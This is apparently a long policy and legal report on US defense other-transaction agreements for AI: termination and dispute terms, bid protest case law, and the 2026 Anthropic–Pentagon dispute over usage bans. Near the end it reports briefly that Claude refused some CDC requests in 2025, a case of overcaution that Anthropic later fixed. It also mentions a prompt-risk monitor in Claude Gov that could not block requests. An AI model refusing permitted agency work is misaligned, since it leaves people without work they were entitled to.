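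The termination rules are changing as part of a wider rewrite of the FAR. The Department of Energy's *RFO Parts 49 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2025) still covers both sides' duties after a termination notice and the audit of a supplier's settlement proposal. The government has since begun formal rulemaking, and its first four proposals cover terminations among other subjects, according to Law360's *FAR Council Takes Aim At Acquisitions, Contract Terminations*.

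### Writing the exit into an OT agreement

An OT agreement does not automatically include termination or dispute clauses. In its 2023 guide, the Department of Defense advises agreements officers to specify when each side may end the agreement, in whole or in part, how much notice it must give, and how to calculate any payment. It also recommends giving the government the right to end the agreement if funding runs short. The department's *Other Transactional Authority Guide* (2002) already had separate sections on changes, disputes and termination. A new online guide, issued on 14 October 2026, keeps much of the 2023 text, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *DoW Issues New Online Guide to Prototype Other Transactions* (2026).

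The payment formula can affect whether a party uses its right to end the agreement. Suppose the government ends a project when the supplier has spent $15 million on a $20 million milestone and finished 60 percent of it. The government owes nothing if it pays only for completed milestones, $12 million if it pays by percentage of completion, and $15 million if it repays costs. The 2023 guide mentions all three methods and suggests choosing among them based on the risks that companies in the industry normally bear.

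When an agreement lets either side end the work, the department advises agreements officers to consider what the government should get in return. They could ask for repayment of the government's investment, or for the data and software made so far, with licences to use them. For an AI system, labelled examples and logs would probably be more useful than a refund.

The department's advice on changes, disputes and termination does not mention stop-work orders, so a team that wants the right to pause work has to think of it on its own. The department suggests that the government may need a right to make changes on its own, for instance to ensure that critical requirements are met, and that the agreement should cover any extra payment. Negotiators could treat a pause as one of those changes. They should also set limits on the right, because the new guide says the FAR's idea of scope does not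 apply to prototype OT agreements, so a supplier cannot count on the "general scope" limit that protects it under a FAR contract.

Published terms are much shorter than the FAR's. *Contract Negotiations & Common Terms and Conditions* (2019), from NSTXL, a company that manages defense consortia, groups termination and disputes with definitions and project management, and the parties discuss this group after the milestones. DARPA's model terms have long let either side end the agreement if it reasonably concludes that the results will not justify the cost. That side must consult the other and give written notice, and the two then negotiate what each owes. A supplier that objected to how the government was using its model would have trouble relying on this wording, because it is about value for money.

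If an OT agreement has no termination clause, the government can still argue that it has an inherent right to terminate for convenience. The *Christian* decision depended on mandatory regulations, but courts have also relied on this inherent right to read termination rights into contracts, as the Congressional Research Service explains. In *United States v. Corliss Steam-Engine Co.* (1876), for example, the Supreme Court upheld the Navy's power to suspend a contract for ship engines and settle with the builder. It is uncertain whether a court would extend this reasoning to an OT agreement, and no similar doctrine gives a supplier a right to terminate.

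### When the supplier can walk away

Defense officials told GAO that some OT agreements permit mutual termination, which lets a supplier withdraw from a project without the government's consent. GAO does not say how many do. The officials were comparing protections in FAR contracts and OT agreements for weapons production, not mainly AI.

A supplier's right to withdraw can improve safety when the supplier knows about a danger that the government will not act on. For example, a company might discover that attackers can make its model reveal supply routes, while the Army wants to keep using the model until the end of an exercise. If the company can withdraw, it can press the Army to act by threatening to leave. It also has more leverage in a dispute over how the government may use the model, as in the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Without that right, the company can only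 object and perhaps sue for money later.

But a supplier can use the same right for reasons unrelated to safety. It might leave because another customer pays better, or because a re-test found a fault that would be expensive to fix. Even the threat of leaving might persuade an Army office to drop the re-test. If the supplier does leave, the Army may have to rush a replacement into use with less testing.

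The department's 2023 guide mentions that a supplier may ask for a right to terminate, for example when the technology's expected commercial value no longer justifies more investment or when the government fails to act on time. Neither case covers misuse or an unrepaired safety fault. Negotiators could let a supplier leave quickly for either of these reasons, and require much longer notice if it leaves for business reasons.

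Each side's practical ability to stop does not always match its legal rights. The Army can stop using a model at any time, and termination only settles what it owes and what the supplier still has to do. A supplier that hosts the model can switch it off just as easily, but would break the agreement if it had no right to do so. If the model runs on a government network, the supplier may be unable to switch it off.

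### Settling a dispute without the Contract Disputes Act

Since the Department of Defense considers the Contract Disputes Act inapplicable, it suggests that agreements officers work with lawyers on a procedure for referring disputes to more senior people before anyone sues. The agreement can set deadlines for raising and answering a complaint, and specify which defenses a supplier loses by waiting too long. The lawyers also need to check whether the agency may use mediation or arbitration, and when that should be the only option.

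Under DARPA's model terms, for example, the two sides first discuss the dispute, and the party with the complaint then sets it out in writing. Senior representatives of both sides try to reach a joint decision. If they fail, DARPA's director or a delegate decides, so an official of one party settles the dispute within the process. The terms also limit damages to direct losses, up to the amount DARPA has already paid the supplier, even if a breach cost the supplier more.

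Whether the supplier must keep working during a dispute also depends on the agreement. If it doesn't address this, ordinary contract principles would probably apply. Under those principles, a serious breach by one side can free the other from performing, but a minor disagreement does not excuse either side. Each side would have to guess whether a court would consider a breach serious, so switching off a military system on that basis would be risky.

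For an AI system, the parties most need to decide whether the disputed use continues during the dispute. They could agree that the Army will pause that use, the supplier will keep everything else running, and senior officials will decide within five days. Without such a term, the government can continue the disputed use during the procedure.

### Is an OT agreement a contract that a court will enforce?

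If negotiation fails, the obvious place to sue is the Court of Federal Claims. The Tucker Act, the main law allowing money claims against the United States, covers claims based on a contract with the government. An OT agreement seems to be such a contract because it has the basic elements of one and an agreements officer has authority to sign it for the government.

In *Other Transactions Are Government Contracts*, Castellano (2019) argues for the position in the title and expects the courts to ensure that such deals are "never quite the same as doing business in the commercial market". These courts include the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims. Suppliers could then sue for breach, but the government could invoke the special doctrines that favor it, possibly including the inherent right to terminate.

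According to an article on JD Supra, a site that publishes legal analysis, courts and agencies have not considered OT agreements to be contracts subject to the FAR, although the agreements are legally binding. This is compatible with treating an OT agreement as a contract, because a court can enforce a contract that contains none of the FAR's clauses.

Suppliers may also struggle to recover damages in court. McDowell, in *Within the Orbit of the Court of Federal Claims*, describes performance disputes under OT agreements as a "jurisdictional black hole". The Tucker Act covers claims for money, and courts normally presume that a breach of contract entitles the injured party to damages, but they have made exceptions. In *Rick's Mushroom Service v. United States* (2008), the Federal Circuit found no right to damages in an agreement under which the government shared the cost of a farm waste facility.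 It also held that the Contract Disputes Act did not apply, because the government was not buying anything. An OT agreement for shared-cost research could look similar, but one in which the Army pays the whole price of a working system looks much more like a purchase.

McDowell proposes requiring every OT agreement to include a clause that makes the government liable to pay if it breaks the terms. The clause would create the right to payment that the Tucker Act requires, without expanding the court's powers. Until Congress or the department makes the clause compulsory, a supplier can ask for it in negotiations.

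Losing bidders have brought most of the litigation over OT agreements. Morrison Foerster's *Blue Water, Murky Seas* (2026) reports that another judge of the Court of Federal Claims has now accepted jurisdiction over some of their challenges. That does not settle whether a supplier can sue for breach, because challenges to awards fall under a separate part of the Tucker Act that concerns procurements. The judge's decision may still help a supplier argue that a production OT agreement is a purchase of goods or services and belongs under the Contract Disputes Act, whatever the department's guide advises.

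A supplier also needs an agreement with the government itself. An AI developer whose model sits inside another company's product usually has only a commercial agreement with that company, so it might have no claim against the Army. A consortium member may likewise have an agreement only with the consortium's manager. Tillipman notes that the rights and restrictions can then be spread across several agreements, with different remedies in each.

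A company that won in court would get limited relief. The Court of Federal Claims generally awards money, so it would not order the Army to stop using a model for a forbidden purpose. Other federal courts can block unlawful government action, but they usually turn away a supplier that is really trying to enforce a contract. The company would also struggle to put a price on the harm to its reputation. Still, a use limit in the agreement gives the company grounds to sue. Washington Technology explains that OpenAI could not normally sue over other people's Fourth Amendment rights, but it could argue that the government had broken its own promise to respect them.

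### Termination as a means of oversight

Even a clear right to terminate is a weak check on how the government uses AI. Tillipman's main objection is that a supplier can end the agreement only after the conduct it objects to has taken place. OpenAI has said it could terminate its defense agreement if the government broke the terms, but it has not disclosed the rules on notice, cure or disputes. If the government had 30 days to cure a breach, it could continue a forbidden use for most of a month, then stop without losing the agreement. The supplier also has to find out about the use, which may be impossible on a classified network.

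Terminating an agreement can also remove useful functions along with faulty ones. For example, a model that underestimates fuel may still schedule trucks well. The department's advice to consider ending an agreement "in part" helps only if the parties have described each function separately and built the system so that someone can switch off one without the others.

Dependence on a system can also make an agreement harder to end. The government does end OT agreements, as it did with KPMG's antibody treatment work, but stopping a consultant's work is easier than removing software that people use every day. Veterans Affairs had existing tools to fall back on when it dropped its system for spotting suicidal intent. An office that relies on a single AI model for a daily task may have no such fallback.

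Suppliers may be unable to leave either, and a right to terminate is worth much less to them if the government can compel them to stay. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that military commanders had come to rely so heavily on Anthropic's model, Claude, that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

### Thirty days' notice, six months to replace

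Suppose the Army's supply-planning model produces 1,000 plans a day. Either side may end the agreement on 30 days' notice. Replacing the system would take about 180 days, including the award, fine-tuning, testing and security approval. That is fairly quick, since reaching a signed agreement can take months by itself.

If the supplier gives notice, access ends on day 30 and the Army has no system for the next 150 days. If its planners can write 200 plans a day by hand, they would fall short by 800 a day, or 120,000 plans by the time the replacement arrived. The Army would probably make large concessions to keep the supplier, including weaker safety terms.

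Suppose Army testers find that 2 percent of the plans, or 20 a day, dangerously underestimate fuel. The Army can also leave on 30 days' notice, but it would lose 800 plans a day to avoid 20 bad ones, so a commander would very likely keep the system and tell staff to check the fuel figures. The supplier can predict this, so it has less reason to hurry with a repair. Both sides have the same exit right, but it is much more useful to the supplier.

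A wind-down term would require the supplier to keep the existing version running for six months after either side gave notice, at a price fixed in advance. At the average rate of a two-year, $200 million agreement, those six months would cost $50 million, although hosting a finished model should cost much less than developing it.

| Exit terms | Supplier wants to leave | Army finds a dangerous fault |
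|---|---|---|
| 30 days' notice for either side | 150 days without a system | Army probably keeps using it |
| Only the Army may leave | Service continues; supplier may have a claim for money | Army probably keeps using it |
| Six-month wind-down after notice | No gap if the replacement is on time | Army can leave, but uses the faulty version until the replacement is ready |
| Wind-down, plus a right to stop one function at once | No gap, and the supplier can stop supporting a disputed use | Fuel planning stops; other planning continues |

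If the supplier is leaving because of misuse, the plain wind-down would require it to support the disputed use for another six months. Letting either side stop a single function immediately would avoid this, though it would mean doing some planning by hand. The term should also let the Army extend the wind-down if the replacement is delayed. Otherwise, a replacement that took nine months would leave a three-month gap.

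The Army could also shorten the 180 days. If it paid a second company to keep a tested model ready, it might switch within a month, and its 30-day right to leave would become a credible threat. Having planners work without the model for a day every few months would also help, because the calculation depends on whether they can write 200 plans by hand.

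## Can a losing bidder enforce the rules?

Termination and dispute terms protect only the parties to an OT agreement. A company that competed and lost has to rely on a bid protest, a formal challenge to how an agency ran or awarded a purchase. GAO and the Court of Federal Claims both hear protests over FAR contracts, but GAO hears few about OT agreements, and the court's judges disagree about which ones they can hear.

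Unlike an auditor, a rival can win business if the award is overturned, and it knows the technology well enough to suspect a staged demonstration or an impossible promise. A rival complains within weeks, whereas the inspector general's report on KPMG's antibody work came out more than two years after the award. Protests also make officials explain their decisions. GAO's *Oracle America, Inc* (2018), a decision on a cloud-computing deal, drew on a two-day hearing with testimony from four government witnesses.

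### What GAO will hear

GAO decides protests about procurement contracts. It does not treat an OT agreement as a procurement contract, so it normally dismisses a protest over who won. The exception is a timely protest that an agency is using its OT authority improperly. Even then, GAO reviews only whether the agency had that authority and used it knowingly.

Oracle's protest fell under the exception. In 2017 US Transportation Command wanted to move its old software to the cloud. The Defense Innovation Unit posted a short problem statement for less than two weeks, and 21 companies replied. One of them, REAN Cloud, received a $2.4 million prototype OT agreement to move up to six applications in six months. In August the Army added work on larger groups of systems, called enclaves, raising the agreement's value to about $9 million.

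The enclave work was unfinished when the Army signed a production OT agreement with REAN on 1 February 2018 without a new competition. The agreement had a ceiling of $950 million, about eight times the government's own cost estimate, and other defense offices could place orders under it.

The Army argued that Oracle had no right to protest because it had not replied to the problem statement. GAO disagreed. The statement had included requests for features the command did not want, such as mapping services, and had not made clear that production might follow. Oracle could therefore plausibly say that it would have competed if the notice had been accurate.

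GAO rejected Oracle's argument that the work was too commercial to count as a prototype, because a pilot of commercial technology in a military setting can qualify. It upheld the protest for two other reasons. The prototype agreement did not provide for a follow-on award, and a general announcement that mentioned "possible follow-on production" could not make up for that. REAN also had not completed the prototype project, as the statute required, because the project by then included unfinished enclaves.

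GAO recommended that the Army terminate the production agreement and pay Oracle's costs. The Department of Defense had already cut the agreement's ceiling to $65 million within about two weeks of the protest. After the decision, FedScoop's *From $1B to nothing* reported that REAN would probably get nothing.

An agreements officer can now avoid the first problem by adding one sentence to the prototype agreement. The second is also easier to avoid, because officials may declare success on only part of a project. GAO did not need to decide whether REAN's method was secure or worth the money.

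MD Helicopters protested to GAO after the Army declined to give it a prototype OT agreement for a new attack reconnaissance aircraft. The company argued that the Army had judged its proposal unreasonably and had failed to promote small business participation as the statute required. GAO dismissed the protest in *MD Helicopters, Inc* (2019) because it does not review awards of prototype OT agreements.

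MD Helicopters then sued in federal district court in Arizona. According to *MD Helicopter Decision* (Walsh, 2020), the government told the judge that no statute barred the case. The judge dismissed it anyway, ruling that it belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. The company did not refile there, so nobody ruled on whether the Army had evaluated its proposal fairly.

GAO's rule also excludes protests that allege dishonesty. Lunar Resources told GAO that the winner of a NASA OT agreement had misrepresented something in its proposal. The company admitted that GAO probably could not hear the case but said it felt a "moral obligation" to protest. GAO dismissed the protest, as LaChance explains in *You May Think You Have a Moral Obligation to Protest OTA Award*.

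GAO's *ARiA* decision (2024) gave losing bidders slightly more room to bring a challenge. The case concerned an Army contest for small businesses with ideas for defending AI systems against attack. The announcement cited section 4022 among its legal authorities, although the dispute did not involve an OT agreement. The Army received 133 valid papers and chose eight, and ARiA's ranked 20th. Each of the eight won $10,000 and a place in the next round, after which up to four finalists could propose research contracts worth up to $2 million each.

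The Army argued that GAO had no power over a cash prize. GAO took jurisdiction because the early rounds decided who could compete for a contract. It then dismissed the protest, mainly because ARiA had filed too late. ARiA's main complaint was about Valid Eval, the software the Army used to collect and rank the judges' scores. ARiA argued that the scores varied so much between judges that they might as well have been random. The announcement had named the software, so GAO held that ARiA should have objected before the January deadline for papers, not after losing in February. ARiA, which had no lawyer, also never explained why its own paper deserved a higher score.

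This timing rule makes it hard to challenge a flawed AI evaluation, because a company must object to the scoring method before it has seen any scores, when it has the least evidence that the method is unreliable.

### Three tests in the Court of Federal Claims

The court can hear a protest about an alleged violation of law "in connection with a procurement or a proposed procurement". The government usually argues that a prototype OT agreement is not a procurement or a proposed one, and that a losing bidder should instead sue in a district court under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies.

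A judge accepted that argument in 2019, when SpaceX protested Air Force agreements that helped its competitors develop rockets. The Air Force was helping create a market for public and private customers, and planned to buy launches later through a separate open competition. The judge sent the case to a district court in California, which ruled against SpaceX. Since then, judges of the Court of Federal Claims have mostly treated that case as unusual.

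**Hydraulics International (2022).** The Army wanted better ground power units for servicing helicopters. Its request for white papers covered one prototype, an option for ten more and possible production. Five companies replied, and the Army chose two, according to PubKGroup. Hydraulics, one of the losers, sued.

The judge found that the OT project was connected to a possible purchase because the Army was using it to work out what it needed, which the law treats as the first stage of a procurement. Pratt's Government Contracting Law Report (2025) explains that the follow-on purchase of 150 units did not have to be certain. It also mattered that losing the prototype award shut Hydraulics out of any production award. Crowell & Moring's *Sometimes, the Court of Federal Claims Does Consider OTA Protests* (2022) notes that GAO, the claims court and district courts had all previously dismissed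 OT protests for lack of jurisdiction.

Hydraulics still lost its protest. The judge rejected its arguments that the winners' designs did not meet a requirement for modular units and that the Army had improperly waived that requirement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hydraulics International Loses Protest of Army Prototype Awards* (2022).

**Raytheon (February 2025).** The Missile Defense Agency had been paying Raytheon and Northrop Grumman to develop rival interceptors for hypersonic missiles. In September 2024 it continued with Northrop Grumman and dropped Raytheon. Raytheon alleged that the agency had used criteria it never announced, including a preference for destroying a warhead over breaking up the missile that carries it. It also alleged that the agency had marked Raytheon down for cost risk without examining Northrop Grumman's costs as closely.

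Judge Bonilla (2025), in *Raytheon Company v. United States*, called the court the "de facto forum" for protests over defense OT agreements. His test is whether the agreement is meant to give the government "a direct benefit in the form of products or services". The interceptor agreement clearly met that test, even though the agency had not yet committed to buying an interceptor. He refused to dismiss the case but did not decide whether the agency had treated Raytheon fairly.

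Bonilla also rejected the government's argument that Raytheon had to complete the agreement's dispute procedure before suing. The procedure required a series of notices, meetings and appeals inside the agency, which Bonilla estimated would have taken six months or more. He said the parties cannot limit a court's jurisdiction by contract. An agency therefore cannot use a negotiated dispute clause to block a protest that the court has power to hear.

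### Telesto: an alleged fake and a blackout

Three months later, another judge of the same court took a much narrower view. The Army wanted to merge five business systems, which cover finance, inventory and supply chains, into one. It started the project under its OT authority in November 2022 and announced that it intended to make a follow-on production award if the project succeeded. It planned seven steps and narrowed the field along the way:

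| Step | What the companies did | How many the Army invited onward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sent white papers and evidence of experience | Four |
| 2 | Gave presentations and a first demonstration; proposed work and prices | Three |
| 3 | Negotiated terms with the Army | Three |
| 4 | Built and installed a prototype; gave a second demonstration | Two |
| 5 | Continued the work; gave a third demonstration | Two |
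| 6 | Held final talks with the Army | One |
| 7 | The remaining company develops the system for a limited first deployment | |

The last two companies were Telesto and Accenture, and the Army chose Accenture. Telesto then alleged that Accenture had faked part of its demonstration at step 4. The new system was supposed to work on top of software from the German company SAP. According to Telesto, the demonstration made it look as if Accenture's user interface was exchanging data with the SAP software in real time when it was not.

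Telesto said its technical lead had raised the concern with the Army, and that someone who had worked for one of Accenture's partners confirmed it after the final decision. The Army's record of more than 8,000 pages did not mention the warning or any response to it. Telesto also complained that the Army had made step 5 easier in ways that helped Accenture, had weighed the final ratings irrationally, and had let nontraditional firms have too small a role for the project to qualify.

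In *Telesto Group, LLC v. United States* (2025), Judge Hertling divided an OT project into three periods. At the start, a company can challenge the decision to use an OT agreement and the legality of the announced rules. During the prototype work, the court cannot review anything, which Hertling called "an effective jurisdictional blackout". Once the agency judges the prototype a success and decides to buy it, the court can consider whether the agency broke a statute, a regulation or the competition's announced terms.

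Even after the blackout, the court cannot review how the agency scored the companies. Hertling reasoned that a claim of careless or irrational scoring does not by itself allege a violation of a statute or regulation that applies to OT agreements. He admitted that this "may seem odd", since Congress requires agencies to use a competitive process earlier if they want to skip competition at the production stage.

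Another court might be able to act during the prototype phase, because Hertling's ruling limits only his own court. He wrote that a district court has jurisdiction when an OT project involves no procurement. But a district judge could conclude, as one in Arizona did, that a project designed to lead to a purchase belongs in the Court of Federal Claims. Lawyers writing in Pratt's Government Contracting Law Report read the ruling as leaving no court open during the prototype phase. A company that the Army drops at step 4 could therefore have nowhere to sue until the prototype is finished, perhaps years later.

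The company must still complain to the agency immediately. Under ordinary protest rules, a bidder that notices a defect and says nothing until it loses has waived the objection. Hertling applied the same principle to Telesto, even though the company could not have known whether any court would hear its case. When the Army announced the changes to step 5, a Telesto executive had replied that the company was "looking forward to the updated [s]tep 5 scope". Hertling treated this reply as a sign that Telesto accepted the changes.

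Hertling then ruled on every claim in case a higher court decided that he had jurisdiction, and he rejected them all. The Army had changed step 5 for both companies equally. It had also given reasons for preferring Accenture, which had a lower price and the only "excellent" rating among the demonstrations that counted. Judges already defer to agencies on technical scores, and Hertling thought they should defer even more when an agency is still working out what it needs. He also accepted the Army's broad view of what counts as a significant contribution by nontraditional firms over Telesto's count of labor hours.

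Hertling did not decide whether the demonstration was fake. Real-time integration was not among the Army's criteria for step 4, so it made "no difference, as the Army was not looking for it". In an AI purchase, if the Army does not list accuracy on fuel estimates as a criterion, a company could fake that part of a demonstration, and a rival who proved it would still lose.

Telesto may also have missed its best argument. Hertling pointed out in a footnote that a Department of Defense regulation limited prototype OT agreements to projects directly relevant to weapons or weapon systems, and business software did not appear to qualify. The statute is broader and covers projects that make military personnel more effective. Hertling did not pursue the point because Telesto had not raised it. If the regulation still applies, a rival could try the same argument against an OT agreement for a supply-planning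 model.

### Who may protest

A protester must also show that it has enough at stake. The leading case arose from an AI purchase. Percipient.ai sells software that uses computer vision to find objects in images. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, had awarded the contractor CACI a FAR contract for a larger system. Percipient did not bid on it, but argued that the agency and CACI had broken a law favoring commercial products because CACI was developing its own software without properly considering Percipient's.

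In 2024, a three-judge panel of the Federal Circuit let Percipient sue. The full court reheard the case and reversed that decision in August 2025, ruling that only an actual or prospective bidder for the government's contract may protest. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal on 12 January 2026, which left the ruling in place (Bleicher 2026).

The ruling is a problem for AI companies because many of them supply one component of a larger product. A model developer that loses a place on a defense contractor's team is not a bidder for the contractor's OT agreement. The soldiers who will use the system are not bidders either, and neither is an outside group that has found a flaw in it. GAO can be more generous to companies that did not bid, as Oracle's case showed. The law firm Pillsbury cites a 2025 decision in which GAO let a small business challenge a solicitation's terms without bidding.

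A company can qualify as a bidder and still have its protest dismissed. In 2025 Hydraulics International returned to the Court of Federal Claims to challenge the Army's plan to buy 202 helicopter power units from Sun Test Systems, one of the two companies chosen for the earlier prototypes. PubKGroup reports that Hydraulics claimed it could supply the same functions at a much lower price. The judge called the Army's conduct "deeply troubling" because it had done no meaningful market research, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hydraulics' Protest Tossed for Inability to Produce Power Unit* (2025). He still dismissed the case because Hydraulics could not have delivered a compliant unit in time, which left the Army's violation without a remedy. Pillsbury's *COFC Slams Army's Market Research* describes the same result.

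### The law in late 2026

The Federal Circuit appears not to have ruled on protests over OT agreements by early December 2026. An appeal to that court from the first Hydraulics case was dismissed in March 2023. Judges of the Court of Federal Claims do not have to follow one another's decisions, so a company's chances depend partly on which judge it gets. Morrison Foerster reported that another judge accepted jurisdiction over some OT challenges in 2026.

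A July 2026 ruling on a related kind of award also favored protesters. *Court of Federal Claims determines that it has bid protest jurisdiction* (Bradel, 2026) reports that a judge let a company that had finished two rounds of small-business research challenge the government's failure to give it a later-stage award. The ruling does not settle the question for OT agreements, which rest on different statutes.

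The government accepts that a company may challenge the decision to use an OT agreement, either at GAO or in the Court of Federal Claims. It is also fairly settled that a company can protest a production award in that court, even when the agency makes the award under OT authority, because the agency is plainly buying something. PubKGroup describes a case in which the judge looked at what the Army was acquiring rather than what it called the agreement. The main disagreement is about the period between those two decisions, when the agency tests prototypes and drops companies.

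### A check on awards, or a source of delay?

Bonilla thinks agencies should not be able to spend billions of dollars a year through OT agreements without facing a court. Oracle's protest is the best evidence for that view. An auditor might have found the same faults, but probably after the money was spent. Oracle's lawyers raised them within three weeks of the award, and the department paused new orders two days later.

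The case for limiting protests is also reasonable. Agencies choose OT agreements partly for speed, and a large company can use a protest to slow down a smaller rival. GAO took 100 days to decide Oracle's case, and Bonilla took 99 days just to rule that Raytheon's case could proceed. Hertling cites a law journal article by Joshua Fix that proposes shielding OT agreements from protests to keep them flexible.

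The harm from such a delay depends on the project. Raytheon's dispute concerned a phase of work due to run until 2030, so three months was a small part of it. An office buying an AI model might find after three months that the supplier had released a better one, or that a team of engineers had moved on to other customers.

A timely GAO protest over a FAR contract normally pauses work automatically, though the agency can override the pause. In April 2026 the Federal Circuit declined to make it harder for judges to undo such an override (Lyskawa 2026, *Fed. Circ. Won't Make It Harder To Undo CICA Stay Overrides*). A company suing over an OT agreement in the Court of Federal Claims gets no automatic pause and must ask the judge to order one.

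The known cases are too few to show which effect is larger. Most ended in dismissal or defeat for the protester, which suggests that protests have rarely stopped an OT project. Protests may still influence officials who want to avoid them, but this is hard to observe.

### A rival that knows the model is unsafe

Suppose a company loses the Army's $200 million supply-planning project and believes that the winner's model dangerously underestimates fuel. Whether anyone will hear its complaint depends on how it frames the problem:

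| Complaint | GAO | Court, if the judge follows *Telesto* | Court, if the judge follows *Raytheon* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Army had no authority to use an OT agreement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Army scored the fuel test carelessly | No | No | Probably, but with deference to the Army |
| The Army skipped a fuel test that its announcement promised | No | Yes, if the rival objected promptly | Probably, if the rival objected promptly |
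| The Army awarded production before the prototype was complete | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The supplier broke a safety clause after the award | No | No | No |

The complaints most likely to get a hearing are about authority and competition, and winning one would not necessarily make the model safer. In Oracle's case, GAO advised the Army to hold a competition, justify doing without one, or check whether its OT authority allowed an award. If GAO gave similar advice on the supply-planning model, the Army could run a proper competition, choose the same company and sign an agreement with the same weak safety terms.

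Once work begins, a rival has almost no standing to complain about the supplier's performance. In the Federal Circuit's *Smith v. US* (2026), a protester alleged that the contractor Leidos had given the Air Force "frivolous AI generated" designs and broken its contract. The court held that these claims were outside protest jurisdiction because they alleged wrongdoing by Leidos, not the Air Force. The protest was also nearly two years late. The decision did not depend on OT law, but the same reasoning would probably defeat a rival's complaint that the Army's supplier had stopped re-testing its model after updates.

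A losing bidder would most likely bring safety into a protest through the requirement for a successful prototype. GAO treated everything the Army had added to REAN's agreement as part of the project REAN had to complete. If the supply-planning agreement made a fuel test on 300 past problems part of the prototype, and the Army awarded production without running it, a rival could argue that the project was incomplete and that the Army had no authority to skip a new competition.

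The rival would first have to find out about the test, and it normally cannot read the winner's agreement before it protests. The Army and the supplier could also agree to drop the test before the Army declares success.

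## What happened when the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over permitted uses?

Once an agreement is signed, a supplier that negotiated limits on use has more say in how the government uses the system than a losing bidder, which has almost none. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic insisted on keeping its bans on using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense wanted the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. When the talks failed, the department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Anthropic sued in two courts. It won in one and lost in the other, and in November 2026 it was waiting to hear whether the second court would reconsider.

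### Claude's limits before the dispute

Intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed the two-year prototype OT agreement with the company, worth up to $200 million.

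The military also used Claude through other companies. Tillipman writes that on classified networks, Claude ran inside Maven Smart System, a platform from the contractor Palantir. Some of the limits on use were therefore in terms that Anthropic's commercial partners, rather than the government, had accepted.

By January 2026 the usage policy for these partners was looser than the public one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lin called it "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see what military users asked. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but it could not block anything and Anthropic could not read the scores, so the company would have learned of a breach only if somebody told it.

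### The January 2026 memo

In fall 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then made the demand general policy. In an AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, he ordered staff to put "any lawful use" language into "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured" within 180 days, or by 8 July. He also told them to "utilize models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads the second instruction as covering both contract terms and technical safeguards, since a model that refuses a lawful request also limits lawful use. She quotes the memo's reasoning that "the risks of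 not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

An OT agreement is not a procurement contract, so a lawyer could ask whether a memo about contracts and procurement covers one. The department's conduct suggests that it saw no exception for OT agreements. No statute requires the clause, and Hegseth or a successor could withdraw the memo. Until then, the department's negotiators have to include the clause, even though the terms of an OT agreement are supposed to be open to negotiation.

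### What each side argued

Between 4 December 2025 and 4 March 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He presented the bans on both uses as limits of the product, based on training and testing, and said Anthropic was not second-guessing military operations. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

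The department objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations go ahead. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power over" the department. Michael gave three examples of the problem:

- At a meeting on 4 December, he said, Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a ban.
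- An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, in a remark to a software vendor.
- In 2025 Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

The real-time call is the most serious of these if Michael's account is right, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a company to answer. The other two are weaker. Before the department took any action, Amodei had told it that Anthropic did not object to the operation. The disease agency was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the refusals.

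Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, makes the department's case without relying on these incidents. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to the "operational uncertainty" that follows when the supplier of an essential system keeps control over lawful military uses. This objection is a reasonable ground for choosing a different supplier, but it less clearly justifies punishing the original one.

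### From ultimatum to designation

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. According to an undisputed account by Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry for national defense, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

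Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted.

Before the deadline, at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump posted an order on social media telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave agencies such as the Department of Defense six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, whether or not the activity was related to defense.

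The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated Monday, 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March. On 4 March, Anthropic received letters, and Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here". Anthropic (2026) says in its appeal brief that it did not see one of the underlying determinations until 19 March.

The General Services Administration had already taken Claude off its USAi platform, the Treasury had ended its use, and the Energy Department's nuclear security agency had issued stop-work orders. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the ceiling of its OT agreement.

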